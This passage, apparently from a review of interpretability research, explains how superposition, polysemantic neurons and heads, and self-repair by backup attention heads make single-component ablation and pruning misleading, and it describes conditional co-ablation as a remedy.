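| 0.05 to 0.08 | Eight features in five neurons |
| 0.04 or less | Each feature in a different pair of neurons |

In the first row, deleting one neuron at a time gives exactly the right answer. In the second row, it works for three neurons and fails for two. Those two carry a binary code, in which feature A activates both neurons, B only the first and C only the second. In an idealized version with weights of 1 and −1, the readout for A has a bias of −1, so it needs both neurons to be active. Deleting the first neuron removes B and leaves C intact. It also makes the network output C instead of A whenever A is present,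 but a researcher who scores only A would record just the loss of A.

In the last row, the five neurons form ten pairs, one for each feature, and each neuron belongs to four pairs. Deleting one neuron leaves four features with one neuron each, and each of those neurons also helps represent three undamaged features.

Elhage and colleagues point out as a weakness of the experiment that copying the input does not require a ReLU in the hidden layer. If the layer has a bias, training shifts the neurons into the range where the ReLU leaves its input unchanged. They therefore moved to a task that needs the nonlinearity.

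### Computing with shared neurons

The new task was to output the absolute value of each feature, with inputs between −1 and 1 and separate weights into and out of the hidden layer. Each feature needs two neurons, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. With three features and six neurons, training produced this solution. Deleting the neuron for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ removes the output for positive $x_1$ but changes nothing for negative $x_1$, so even without superposition, whether the neuron appears necessary depends on the test inputs.

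With 100 features and 40 neurons, some features had to share a neuron or go unrepresented. Each neuron represented one feature as long as features were active at least 30 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent the layer was a mix of single-feature and polysemantic neurons, and the most important features tended to have their own neurons. At 0.1 per cent every neuron was highly polysemantic. Many neurons in the mixed layers had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. The inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would nearly all contain the main feature, so a researcher who labelled the neuron from those inputs would not expect deleting it to damage the other features.

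Some neurons corrected errors caused by others. In one recurring pattern, a neuron takes feature 1 with weight 2 and feature 2 with weight −1/2, and sends its activation to the two outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. When $x_1 = 1$ and feature 2 is absent, the activation is 2. Output 1 gets the correct value of 1, but output 2 gets a false 4. A second neuron then inhibits output 2 strongly enough to push it below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero. If a researcher deletes the second neuron, the false 4 returns. A test with only feature 2 present would miss this, because there is no false output to correct in that case.

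Later toy experiments suggest that knowing a network's features is not enough to know its algorithm. *Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models* describes a network trained to recognize valid pairs of first and last names. The network partly used the mechanism the researchers had designed by hand, but some neurons used another strategy without superposition. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* reports that the network trained on the pairwise AND task differs in key ways from the sparse design described earlier. *Compressed Computation* likewise reports dense circuits for that task.

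One disputed toy network seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) traced this apparent success to a noisy residual stream that mixed the network's inputs.

### Skip-trigrams and two attention heads

The attention-head experiments went through a similar correction. In its May 2023 update, Anthropic trained one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred unusually often. A skip-trigram is a rule such as "if token 0 appeared earlier and the present token is 1, the next token is 4", written [0]…[1] → [4]. A second rule might be [0]…[2] → [5]. A head that attends to token 0 cannot implement both rules, because its OV circuit, which determines its output, receives only the token it attends to. Anthropic called such rules "OV-incoherent".

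When the data contained more incompatible rules than the network had heads, the network spread each rule over at least two heads. The team called this superposition across heads and warned against studying one head in isolation. On that reading, ablating one head would weaken several rules and leave the other heads' errors uncorrected.

The team did not yet know what algorithm the heads were running. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) worked it out for a simpler network and found that two heads can implement a large number of these rules without error. Head 0 attends to the current token and predicts as if token 0 had appeared, so a 1 always raises the logit of 4. If token 0 has appeared, head 1 attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, head 1 attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of head 0's output.

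Suppose head 0 raises the logit by 5. Zero-ablating each head has the following effect on the logit of token 4 when the present token is 1:

| Earlier text | Intact | Head 0 ablated | Head 1 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains token 0 | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Lacks token 0 | 0 | −5 | +5 |

Head 1 supplies the condition in the rule, but a researcher who tests only prompts where the rule applies will conclude that head 0 does everything and head 1 does nothing. Resample ablation makes head 1 look essential when the replacement activation comes from a prompt without token 0, because that activation cancels head 0's correct prediction.

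In trained networks, however, each head made the predictions for some rules and cancelled predictions for the rest. Ablating either head would therefore remove some rules and make others apply even when their conditions weren't met. The computation uses both heads and needs no others. Anthropic was no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word, at least in the strict sense of features as directions.

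### A task that one head could have done

Researchers outside Anthropic then built an "OV-coherent" model, in which the current token is always the same and the hard part is combining two earlier tokens. Each sequence contains two signal tokens from 1 to 4 (possibly the same one twice) among irrelevant ones, and ends in a 0. At the 0, the network must output a label for the pair, which can be any of ten possible pairs.

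Their two-head network solved this perfectly by elimination. Head 0 attended to whichever token in the sequence came first in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, and head 1 used the order 1, 4, 3, 2. Take a sequence with a 3 and a 4. Head 0 attends to the 3, which implies there is no 2, and raises the logits of (1, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 4). Head 1 attends to the 4, which implies there is no 1, and raises the logits of (2, 4), (3, 4) and (4, 4), so the correct pair, (3, 4), is the only one that both heads raise.

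In an idealized version with equal boosts, ablating either head here leaves a three-way tie. For the pair (1, 1), however, head 1 seems dispensable, because head 0 attends to a 1 only if there is nothing else and so identifies (1, 1) by itself. For (2, 2) the roles are reversed. Averaged over all pairs, the two heads would look about equally important, which is accurate but doesn't show how they divide the work.

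A critic of the model pointed out that one head could do the whole task by attending equally to both signal tokens and raising the logit of every pair containing either one, so that the correct pair gets two boosts. This needs a head with at least four internal dimensions, and the heads in the main experiment had five, so a shortage of heads did not force the network to spread the task over two. The model's builders largely accepted the objection, but noted that two heads with one internal dimension each could also solve the task, and that this case is harder to explain away. If ablating a head hurts performance on the task, that shows the trained network relies on the head, but not that the task had to be distributed.

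### Five attentional features in two heads

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) came closer to the original toy models by building in the shortage. The team generated five "attentional features", each with its own attention pattern $A_i$ and its own output weights $V_i$, both highly sparse. The target was the combined output of all five on random data $X$, followed by a ReLU. The network had only two heads and learned one matrix $M$, which mixed the five patterns into two and the five sets of output weights into two. Multiplying out the two heads gives

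$$\sum_{h=1}^{2}\Big(\sum_i M_{hi}A_i\Big)X\Big(\sum_j M_{hj}V_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j}(M^{\mathsf T}M)_{ij}\,A_i X V_j.$$

The matrix $M^{\mathsf T}M$ has the same role as $W^{\mathsf T}W$ in the original toy models. Its diagonal holds the five wanted terms, and every other entry pairs the attention pattern of one feature with the output weights of another. The learned columns of $M$ formed a geometry that strongly resembled the earlier shapes. The effect tended to disappear when the output weights were dense, much as superposition disappeared for dense features.

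Suppose the five columns form a regular pentagon with one corner along head 1. Ablating either head then fails to isolate a feature. Ablating head 1 removes the feature at that corner, but it also cuts two of the others to 90 per cent of their strength and the remaining two to 35 per cent. Ablating head 2 leaves the first feature untouched and cuts the same two pairs to 10 and 65 per cent.

Of the four attention models, this one provides the best evidence for superposition across heads, but it is also the least like a transformer. It receives its attention patterns as input, whereas a real head computes its own.

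### Circuits that share every neuron

Sharing can be complete even without interference. *Circuits in Superposition 2* describes a general way to pack many small networks into one larger network while keeping errors under control over many layers. *Ping pong computation in superposition* treats the special case where exactly one small circuit runs at a time, and reduces the error to zero.

The construction divides each layer into blocks of neurons and assigns a circuit to each combination of an origin block and a target block. Eight blocks therefore give 8 × 8 = 64 circuits. In the smallest version each block is one neuron, and each circuit's weight matrix from one layer to the next has a single nonzero entry, so it has rank one. The input arrives with labels for its origin and target, and the computation runs as follows:

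1. The input value sits in the origin neuron.
2. The target label adds a large negative bias to every other block neuron in the next layer, so only the target neuron can fire.
3. The connection between the two neurons, together with a bias set by the origin label, performs one step of the circuit.
4. The roles swap, and the value bounces back to the origin neuron in the following layer.

One label takes eight neurons, one per block, and the other can be a three-digit binary code. This brings the layer to 8 + 8 + 3 = 19 neurons for 64 circuits.

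Every neuron belongs to more than one circuit. Deleting an origin or target neuron disables the eight circuits that start or end there. Deleting one neuron of the binary label is worse, because it sends the values of 32 circuits to the wrong place.

Pruning would still work for one circuit at a time. On inputs for the circuit from block 2 to block 5, it would correctly keep neurons 2 and 5 and the labels, and discard the other blocks. But it would be a mistake to conclude that neuron 5 exists only for this circuit, since seven others use it too. Deleting connections avoids this problem because the connection from neuron 2 to neuron 5 serves only one circuit. Similarly, Bushnaq and colleagues report that methods that split up a network's weights can recover toy mechanisms that do not line up with neurons or heads.

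This network was designed rather than trained, and the evidence for it is narrower than for the trained toys. Its author tested a similar construction with a single layer, and there is no evidence that training would produce this network. The design also works only if one circuit is active at a time, while a language model presumably runs many at once.

### From toy networks to language models

The trained toy networks show that ordinary training can produce networks in which deleting one component damages several features, makes one feature look like another, or has no effect on the prompts a researcher happened to choose. Because the features are known, researchers can identify the cause of each of these errors.

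These toy networks do not show how often such errors occur in language models, because the error rate depends on quantities that the researchers set by hand. In the network with ten features and five neurons, single-neuron deletion is perfectly reliable when each feature has a 0.5 chance of being active, but unreliable for every neuron when that chance is 0.08. Language models probably contain features on both sides of that range. Elhage and colleagues note that a feature for a little-known person would be active on fewer than one token in a million, but a feature for "this text is in English" would be active much of the time. The error rate also depends on the importance of each feature, the correlations between features and the number of features competing for each neuron. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

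Work on toy networks predicted that some connections between features arise only because the features share dimensions, and Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied these connections in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread confirmed one such connection in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss. The note also reported helpful and harmful connections at every size, so keeping only the largest would discard some helpful ones and retain some harmful ones.

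## Observations of neurons and heads in trained models

Researchers have tried to measure directly how widely language models spread their features, mostly by examining activations and weights. These methods show where information is present, but not whether the model uses it there.

### Features that need several neurons

For *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, published in 2023, the team searched for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The features included parts of speech, programming languages, compound words and facts about people. For each one, the team collected text with and without the feature, recorded the MLP activations $h$, and trained a probe that could use at most $k$ neurons. The probe reports the feature when

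$$b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j h_j > 0, \qquad |S| \le k.$$

If a probe limited to one neuron ($k = 1$) is accurate, that neuron tracks the feature. To find out how many neurons a feature needs, the team lowered $k$ from 256 to 1, retraining the probe at each step on the neurons with the largest weights.

Detecting compound words reliably took several neurons. The team tested 21 of these words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many single neurons in the early layers distinguished "social security" from other phrases containing "social" or "security", but on a wider range of text they also fired for many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. The summed activation of three such neurons was almost always higher for "social security" than for anything else. Superposition suits this task well because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token,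 so the features are never active together.

Pruning faces a different problem when a feature is spread over three neurons than when it is spread over a hundred. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 for "social security", every other phrase activates at most two of them, and a later layer detects the phrase only when their sum is above 2.5. Deleting any one of the three then prevents detection, so all three get high scores and are kept. The researcher finds the right neurons but may describe them wrongly, because each also responds to many other phrases.

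In an idealised model of superposition, neurons have large input weights and large negative biases, so they activate only when several inputs are present together. The team multiplied the two quantities for every neuron and found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the MLP layers. This is indirect evidence that those layers have more superposition than later ones, provided that the idealised model describes real neurons.

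### Features with a neuron of their own

The same study found neurons in the middle layers that seemed to track a single feature of the whole context, such as French text or code in the language Go. One neuron in the one-billion-parameter model fired on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

Ablating the French neuron (setting it to zero) in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent and hardly affected other text. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, ablating one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent. A neuron can therefore track a feature closely even when the model barely depends on that neuron, presumably because other neurons carry similar information.

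A probe trained to find the smallest sufficient set of neurons will tend to miss others that carry the same signal. If ten neurons carry it, a probe with $k = 1$ can use any one of them, so a small $k$ does not show that the feature is confined to few neurons. A large $k$ is also ambiguous. The study gives the example of an "athlete" feature, which a model could represent with a separate neuron for each sport. Detecting all athletes would take many neurons, but each would respond to one sport, and deleting it would affect only that sport. The team could check for this by seeing whether only one of the neurons fired for each athlete. That check fails for combinations such as "living female soccer player", where three single-purpose neurons fire together.

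Proving that a neuron has only one role is harder still. One neuron identified titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 0.95. But by raw count, paper titles made up less than half of its activations, and most of the rest were section headings. The test data contained too few headings to reveal this. Looking only at the strongest activations can also mislead. For one highly polysemantic neuron, 16 of the top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

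Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but the trend varied by feature, with little change for parts of speech and compound words. Some broad features may split as models grow, so that one neuron for capital letters is replaced by separate neurons for abbreviations, programming constants and shouting. All seven models had the same architecture and training data, and even the largest is small by present standards.

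### Heads with more than one role

An attention head is harder to label than a neuron because its output is a vector. In GPT-2 small, each head outputs 64 numbers, and a shared matrix then maps the heads' outputs into the residual stream. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) joined the outputs of all 12 heads in a layer into one vector of 768 numbers. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on these vectors, a network that rewrites each one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

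Because the heads' outputs sit side by side in the vector, each learned direction $d_i$ has one slice per head. The length of the slice $d_{i,k}$ indicates how strongly head $k$ writes feature $i$, and the head's share is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

If a feature has slices of length 0.8 and 0.6 for two heads and zeros elsewhere, those heads' shares are 57 and 43 per cent. For each of the model's 144 heads, the team took the ten features with the highest shares and looked for a common theme. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, so the team estimated that about 90 per cent of the heads perform at least two different tasks.

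That figure depends on human judgements about a small sample of features. An SAE may split one job into features that look unrelated, and a person may miss what they have in common. The features for head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits and also completes web addresses. The team checked this without the SAE by ablating each head in layer 10 in turn, and removing 10.2 hurt performance most on both tasks. This is good evidence that 10.2 is polysemantic, but the estimate for the other heads rests on the features alone.

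*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, with a tool that displays a head's behaviour over a broad range of text. Earlier work had found an early head that helps the model track the width of a line. The tool showed that this head also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of a long word. The head's activations for the three roles fell into separate clusters. A pruning explanation of line breaking would correctly keep this head, but the label "line-width head" would describe only one of its three known roles.

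When the team varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the examples had suggested that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999.

In earlier work, another head had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it more generally found and copied content that the model had marked as relevant. Its activations formed one continuous cloud, and once the head had transformed them, features for "correct answer" lay close to features for other relevant content. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one role, though they examined only a handful of examples. If they are right, the multiple-choice label was too narrow, and pruning on multiple-choice prompts alone could not have corrected it.

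A third head was only partly understood. In 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one city out of place, the country's token attended most to the misplaced city 98 per cent of the time. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" because an earlier head had written information about Zambia there, which could not be worked out from the attended words alone. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

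### Several heads behind one answer

Pruning by heads is difficult when a head has several roles, and also when a role spans several heads. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Because the residual stream is a sum, they could apply the model's final matrix to one head's output and measure how much that output directly raised each token's logit. They also split each head's contribution by the token it came from.

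Several heads promoted the right answer in different ways. Some drew facts from the subject regardless of the question, and promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asked for his country. Others responded to "country" and promoted many countries regardless of the subject. Mixed heads did both, and MLP blocks also promoted countries in general. Most of these mechanisms could not do the task alone.

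Two of the mixed heads show how the sum works. For the Colosseum prompt, head 26.8 raised the logit of "Rome" by 1.21 and "Italy" by 1.07, while head 23.22 raised "Rome" by 0.94 and "Italy" by 1.26. Together they favour "Italy", 2.33 to 2.15. Head 26.8 helps if a researcher scores the logit of "Italy" but hurts, at least in its direct effect, if the score is "Italy" minus "Rome".

These heads share the work, but this need not be superposition, since contributions from different sources can simply add up. Chughtai and colleagues had in fact chosen factual recall in the hope of finding superposition across heads. They had in mind a case in which two heads, X and Y, handle three answers:

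| Task | Active heads | Change in A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | X and Y | +2, 0, 0 |
| B | X | +1, +2, −2 |
| C | Y | +1, −2, +2 |

Removing X on task A would leave only Y's output, and the model would answer C. The team concluded that factual recall did not fit this description, because the model used the requested relation too little when extracting facts about the subject.

Some heads that appear to share a task handle different cases of it. GPT-2 small has two heads in layer 5 that perform induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current text and predicting what followed it. The two looked redundant, but Kissane and colleagues compared their SAE features and found that head 5.1 mainly responds when at least two tokens match, while head 5.5 also responds when only one does. When the team altered real examples so that only one token matched, head 5.1's average attention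 to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's remained at 0.43. The two heads may look interchangeable if a researcher tests only long matches.

The same SAEs clarified what some heads pass on in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small. Earlier work had listed the important heads and identified a "positional signal", but had not explained what position the signal encoded. The features suggested that it encodes whether the repeated name came before or after "and". The team replaced the relevant attention outputs with those from prompts that had different names and spacing but kept this relation, and 93 per cent of the score remained. When the replacement outputs came from prompts that differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and", 43 per cent remained.

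### Learning smaller attention units

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, tried to find the separate functions inside an attention layer by replacing it with Lorsa, a layer of thousands of small heads that can each write along only one direction. Lorsa is trained to reproduce the original layer's output. For Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 heads of a layer, and only the 64 most active contribute at each token. To save parameters, groups of 64 small heads share the weights that determine where they attend.

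The team then traced each unit back to the original heads by expressing the output of one set as a weighted sum of the outputs of the other. For each unit, they counted the fewest original heads that together accounted for more than 90 per cent of it. About half of the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three. The paper's main text gives the share of units spread over several heads as about 25 per cent, but by these counts it is near half.

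The count depends heavily on the threshold. A unit that gets 88 per cent of its output from one head and 12 per cent from another counts as spanning two heads, although a researcher might reasonably assign it to the first. The count also depends on restricting each unit to one output direction. Induction can copy any token, so Lorsa must split it into many narrow units, including one just for the word "you" that draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7. If two heads share one broad behaviour, the count may include that behaviour hundreds of times.

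In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, set out six open questions that any such replacement must answer:

- How much superposition is there across the heads of a layer?
- Does the model choose where to move information jointly with what to move?
- How many dimensions does the information moved by one attention feature occupy?
- How many dimensions does the choice of where to attend involve?
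- How far do attention features spread across layers?
- How do attention patterns form?

To study superposition across attention heads, researchers trained a model with 100,000 features to imitate one layer of an 18-layer transformer. Each feature could move information using any weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns. When the researchers restricted each feature to one head, the model needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They took this as moderate evidence for superposition across heads.

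Heads that share work without superposition could have the same effect. If three heads copy the same information but attend in slightly different ways, one feature with a mixed pattern can approximate all three, whereas the restricted model may need a feature for each. The experiment therefore shows that single heads are an inefficient unit, but not that the layer has more attention features than it has room for.

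An SAE trained jointly on layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with comparable error. The number of dimensions varied smoothly, with no distinct groups. The largest remaining gap was how the model decides where to attend. In most attempts to break that decision into simple pieces, roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect.

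As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues had "no confirmed example" of superposition across heads in a real language model. They suspected that it exists, but wanted to see a behaviour that makes little sense in any one head and becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. There is better evidence that computation is spread across heads, whether or not it is in superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues split a model's weights into pieces and report that the pieces in attention layers usually span several heads.

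### Polysemantic without superposition

The evidence for superposition is stronger for neurons than for heads, but much of it shows only that neurons are polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes polysemantic neurons as widespread but calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. A component can be polysemantic without superposition in at least three ways, which have different consequences for pruning.

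A layer may have enough dimensions for all its features but represent them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Training puts little pressure on these directions to line up if the features are rarely active together, because the misalignment then causes few errors. In this case, rotating the axes to match the features is enough to make it possible to delete one feature without affecting the others.

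Sometimes even the rotation is unnecessary and only the description needs to change. A network can multiply two numbers using

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}.$$

For $x = 3$ and $y = 1$, this gives 4 − 1 = 3. A neuron involved in the first term looks polysemantic because it responds to both $x$ and $y$, but it responds to a single feature if we count $x + y$ as the feature. Deleting the whole first term leaves −1, which is meaningless as an estimate of either input's importance but easy to understand as the result of losing one step in the calculation.

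A feature may occupy a plane rather than a single direction. Suppose a layer stores the day of the week as one of seven equally spaced points on a circle. Each of the two coordinates responds to several days, and no rotation gives a day its own axis. If Monday lies on the horizontal axis, deleting the vertical coordinate makes Tuesday and Sunday identical. Replacing each coordinate with its average over the seven days puts the activation at the centre of the circle, which represents no day. The sensible unit to delete is the whole plane, preferably by replacing the point with one from another day.

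**Codes without separate features.** A network could memorise eight unrelated facts by giving each a different on/off pattern across three neurons. Every neuron would be on for four of the facts, and deleting one would merge the facts into four pairs. Rotating the axes would not help, because the code has no simpler features to uncover. Pruning could find the three neurons but not assign a meaning to any of them. The most extreme known mathematical constructions of this kind need huge or tiny weights, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce them, though a milder version might appear where a model memorises a lot of arbitrary data.

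Luger and colleagues point out that one head can write unrelated information in different directions, which later layers can tell apart without help from other heads. Their line-width head may work this way. If so, splitting it into three smaller heads would solve the problem, whereas deleting the whole head would always remove all three roles. They add that a neuron cannot do this because it writes along only one direction and needs other neurons to make its meaning clear. They count this dependence on other neurons as superposition by definition. If superposition requires more features than dimensions, however, the rotated pair is a counterexample.

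Researchers can also mistake one feature for several. Chughtai and colleagues found a head in Pythia-2.8b that promotes both sports and countries, which seem like two separate roles. On a wider set of prompts, the head's top tokens were mostly about places, and the team suggested that "basketball" might count as the start of "basketball stadium".

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested for a common version of this mistake. A neuron that fires for both a financial bank and a river bank may just be detecting the word "bank". They compared neuron activations for 407 words with several meanings in nine models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Activations were consistently more alike for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning, with average similarities of 0.117 and 0.076 in the largest model. Among inputs with ambiguous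 words, about 57 per cent of the pairs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word.

This weakens the case for superposition less than the 57 per cent suggests. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word detection, they reclassified only 6.5 to 10.4 per cent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2, which they regard as a lower bound. The correction treats the top 50 neurons for each word as word detectors. With 407 words and 3,072 neurons in a layer, the average neuron would rank in the top 50 for more than six words, so a neuron labelled a word detector may well be polysemantic too.

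Their ablations in GPT-2 also showed that a small set of neurons can carry one meaning of a word. Ablating neurons that favoured one of a word's two meanings raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Ablating neurons that favoured the second meaning raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the first. Ablating the same number of neurons that favoured neither meaning had little effect on perplexity for either set of sentences.

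## Experiments that remove components one at a time and together

Researchers have to delete the same components separately and together to find out whether single deletions mislead in a trained model. They then compare the joint damage with the sum of the separate damages. If the joint damage is much larger, the single-deletion scores underestimate the group's importance. The best-documented case is a set of attention heads in GPT-2 small.

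### Name-movers and their backups

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model completes prompts such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". The right answer is Anna. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit for this task in 2022. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that Tom appears twice. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) carry this information to the final position, where it steers later heads away from Tom. Three name-mover heads then attend to Anna and copy the name to the output. Wang and colleagues also found eight backup name-movers, which do little in the intact model but copy the name when the three main heads are removed.

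Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much these heads matter separately and together. Their score is the margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name, which averages 2.57 in the intact model. Zeroing the heads lowered it as follows:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
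| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads together lowers the margin by 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing each head separately, while the effects of removing a random set of the same size roughly add up. Removing the average backup head alone changes the margin by 0.05, less than 2 per cent of the total, so many cut-offs would discard it. Joint removal reveals the extra damage only when it includes both groups of heads, because within each group the separate drops add up or the joint drop falls slightly short of their sum.

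In the intact model, the name-movers contribute +2.52 directly to the margin, the backups +0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. After the name-movers are removed, the backups contribute +1.68 and the other heads +0.39. The backups gain 1.11 and the other heads 1.17, so the documented backups supply only about half of the compensation. Gong and colleagues also removed the name-movers while holding the backups at their original outputs, so that they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response matters.

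### Self-repair without a backup

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) described the same kind of behaviour at the level of layers, where later layers compensated when they ablated one layer. This behaviour is generally called self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) pointed to two mechanisms for it that don't require a backup component.

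Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard length before later parts of the model use it. Suppose a head contributes a vector of length 3 and everything else contributes a perpendicular vector of length 4. The total length is 5, so after rescaling to length 1 the other contributions have a length of 0.8. If a researcher deletes the head, the total length is 4 and the other contributions have a length of 1 after rescaling, which is 25 per cent more, although the remaining components' outputs have not changed.

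The other mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 5 to a logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 2. Deleting the head removes the 5, but the neurons also stop subtracting 2, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 5.

### Scoring heads before and after a known set is gone

Gong and colleagues turned self-repair into a search method, conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a set $S$ of components already known to matter, and the method looks for components that become more important without it:

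1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate $u$ alone and record the change in the logits, $\delta_u$.
3. Ablate the whole of $S$ and record the new logits as a second baseline.
4. Ablate $S$ and $u$ together, and record the change from the second baseline, $\delta_{u|S}$.
5. Rank the candidates by the growth in their effect, $\mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$.

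The size of a change $v$ is its variance under the intact model's probabilities $p_i$, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \Big\langle \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2 \Big\rangle, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i.$$

Subtracting $\bar v$ discards any shift that all logits share, because such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged. The subtraction in step 5 removes importance that a head already had. The method needs no gradients, and with 141 candidate heads it takes 283 ablated runs over the prompts.

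Gong and colleagues prove two propositions about this comparison. The first is that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model. Their proof uses an output that takes its value from the main component while that component works, and from the backup otherwise. In the intact model, the backup and a component connected to nothing can have the same activation, the same gradient of zero and the same ablation effect of zero. Any score computed from only those three quantities is then the same for both components.

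The second proposition states that the change in a candidate's effect, $\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u$, equals the sum of all interactions between the candidate and one or more members of $S$. The interaction of two components is their joint effect minus their separate effects, and the interaction of three is their joint effect minus all their separate effects and pairwise interactions. If $S$ contains three name-movers, the sum has seven terms: three pairwise, three three-way and one four-way.

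Suppose an output survives as long as any one of three heads works. Deleting one or two of them has no effect, so pair tests measure zero interaction for every pair. Deleting all three destroys the output, so the three-way interaction is 1. If $S$ contains two of the heads, deleting the third has an effect of 0 before those two are deleted and 1 afterwards, so the method detects it.

This result is an algebraic identity that holds for any network, so it is not evidence about how GPT-2 works. It gives only the total of the interaction terms, so a positive pairwise term and a negative three-way term can cancel. A version of the score that uses only pairwise interactions finds the IOI backups almost as well, so higher-order terms seem to matter little for them.

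### How well the method finds the backups

Gong and colleagues removed the three name-movers and ranked the other 141 heads. They graded each ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Score | AUC for the eight backups |
|---|---|
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score, intact model | 0.665 |
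| Single ablation, name-movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two states | 0.941 |

Taking the difference matters more than how the effects are measured. Applying it to the best gradient-based score raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.938. Despite a high AUC, the method's top eight heads include only four of the eight backups.

To check whether the damage alone was responsible, the team searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in lost margin, overall change to the output and depth in the network. Removing these sets instead of the name-movers gave an average AUC of 0.40. The method also scored 0.909 when restricted to heads in layers 9 to 11, where all the backups are, so it was not just favouring late layers.

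The test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had originally identified the backups by removing the name-movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used the intact model to build a second reference set of five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. The method's AUC on this set was 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

The first proposition covers only information about each component by itself, so it does not rule out finding backups without ablation. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracks that of the name-movers in the intact model gave an AUC of 0.93 for identifying the eight backups.

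Gong and colleagues added the method's top eight heads to a circuit that lacked the backups. They measured incompleteness, the gap between how far the margin falls when the name-movers are removed from the full model and how far it falls when they are removed from the circuit. This measure differs from the completeness score defined earlier. Adding the eight heads reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads gave a gap of 0.50. Adding heads chosen only for their effects after the name-movers were removed reduced it further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the right heads.

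The reverse test also gave mixed results. It compared removing the name-movers and the method's eight heads with removing the name-movers and the documented backups. The resulting margins differed by 0.99 on average, a modest improvement over the difference of 1.24 for random heads. The improvement was clearer for the full output distribution, where the divergence was 0.17, against 0.47 for random heads.

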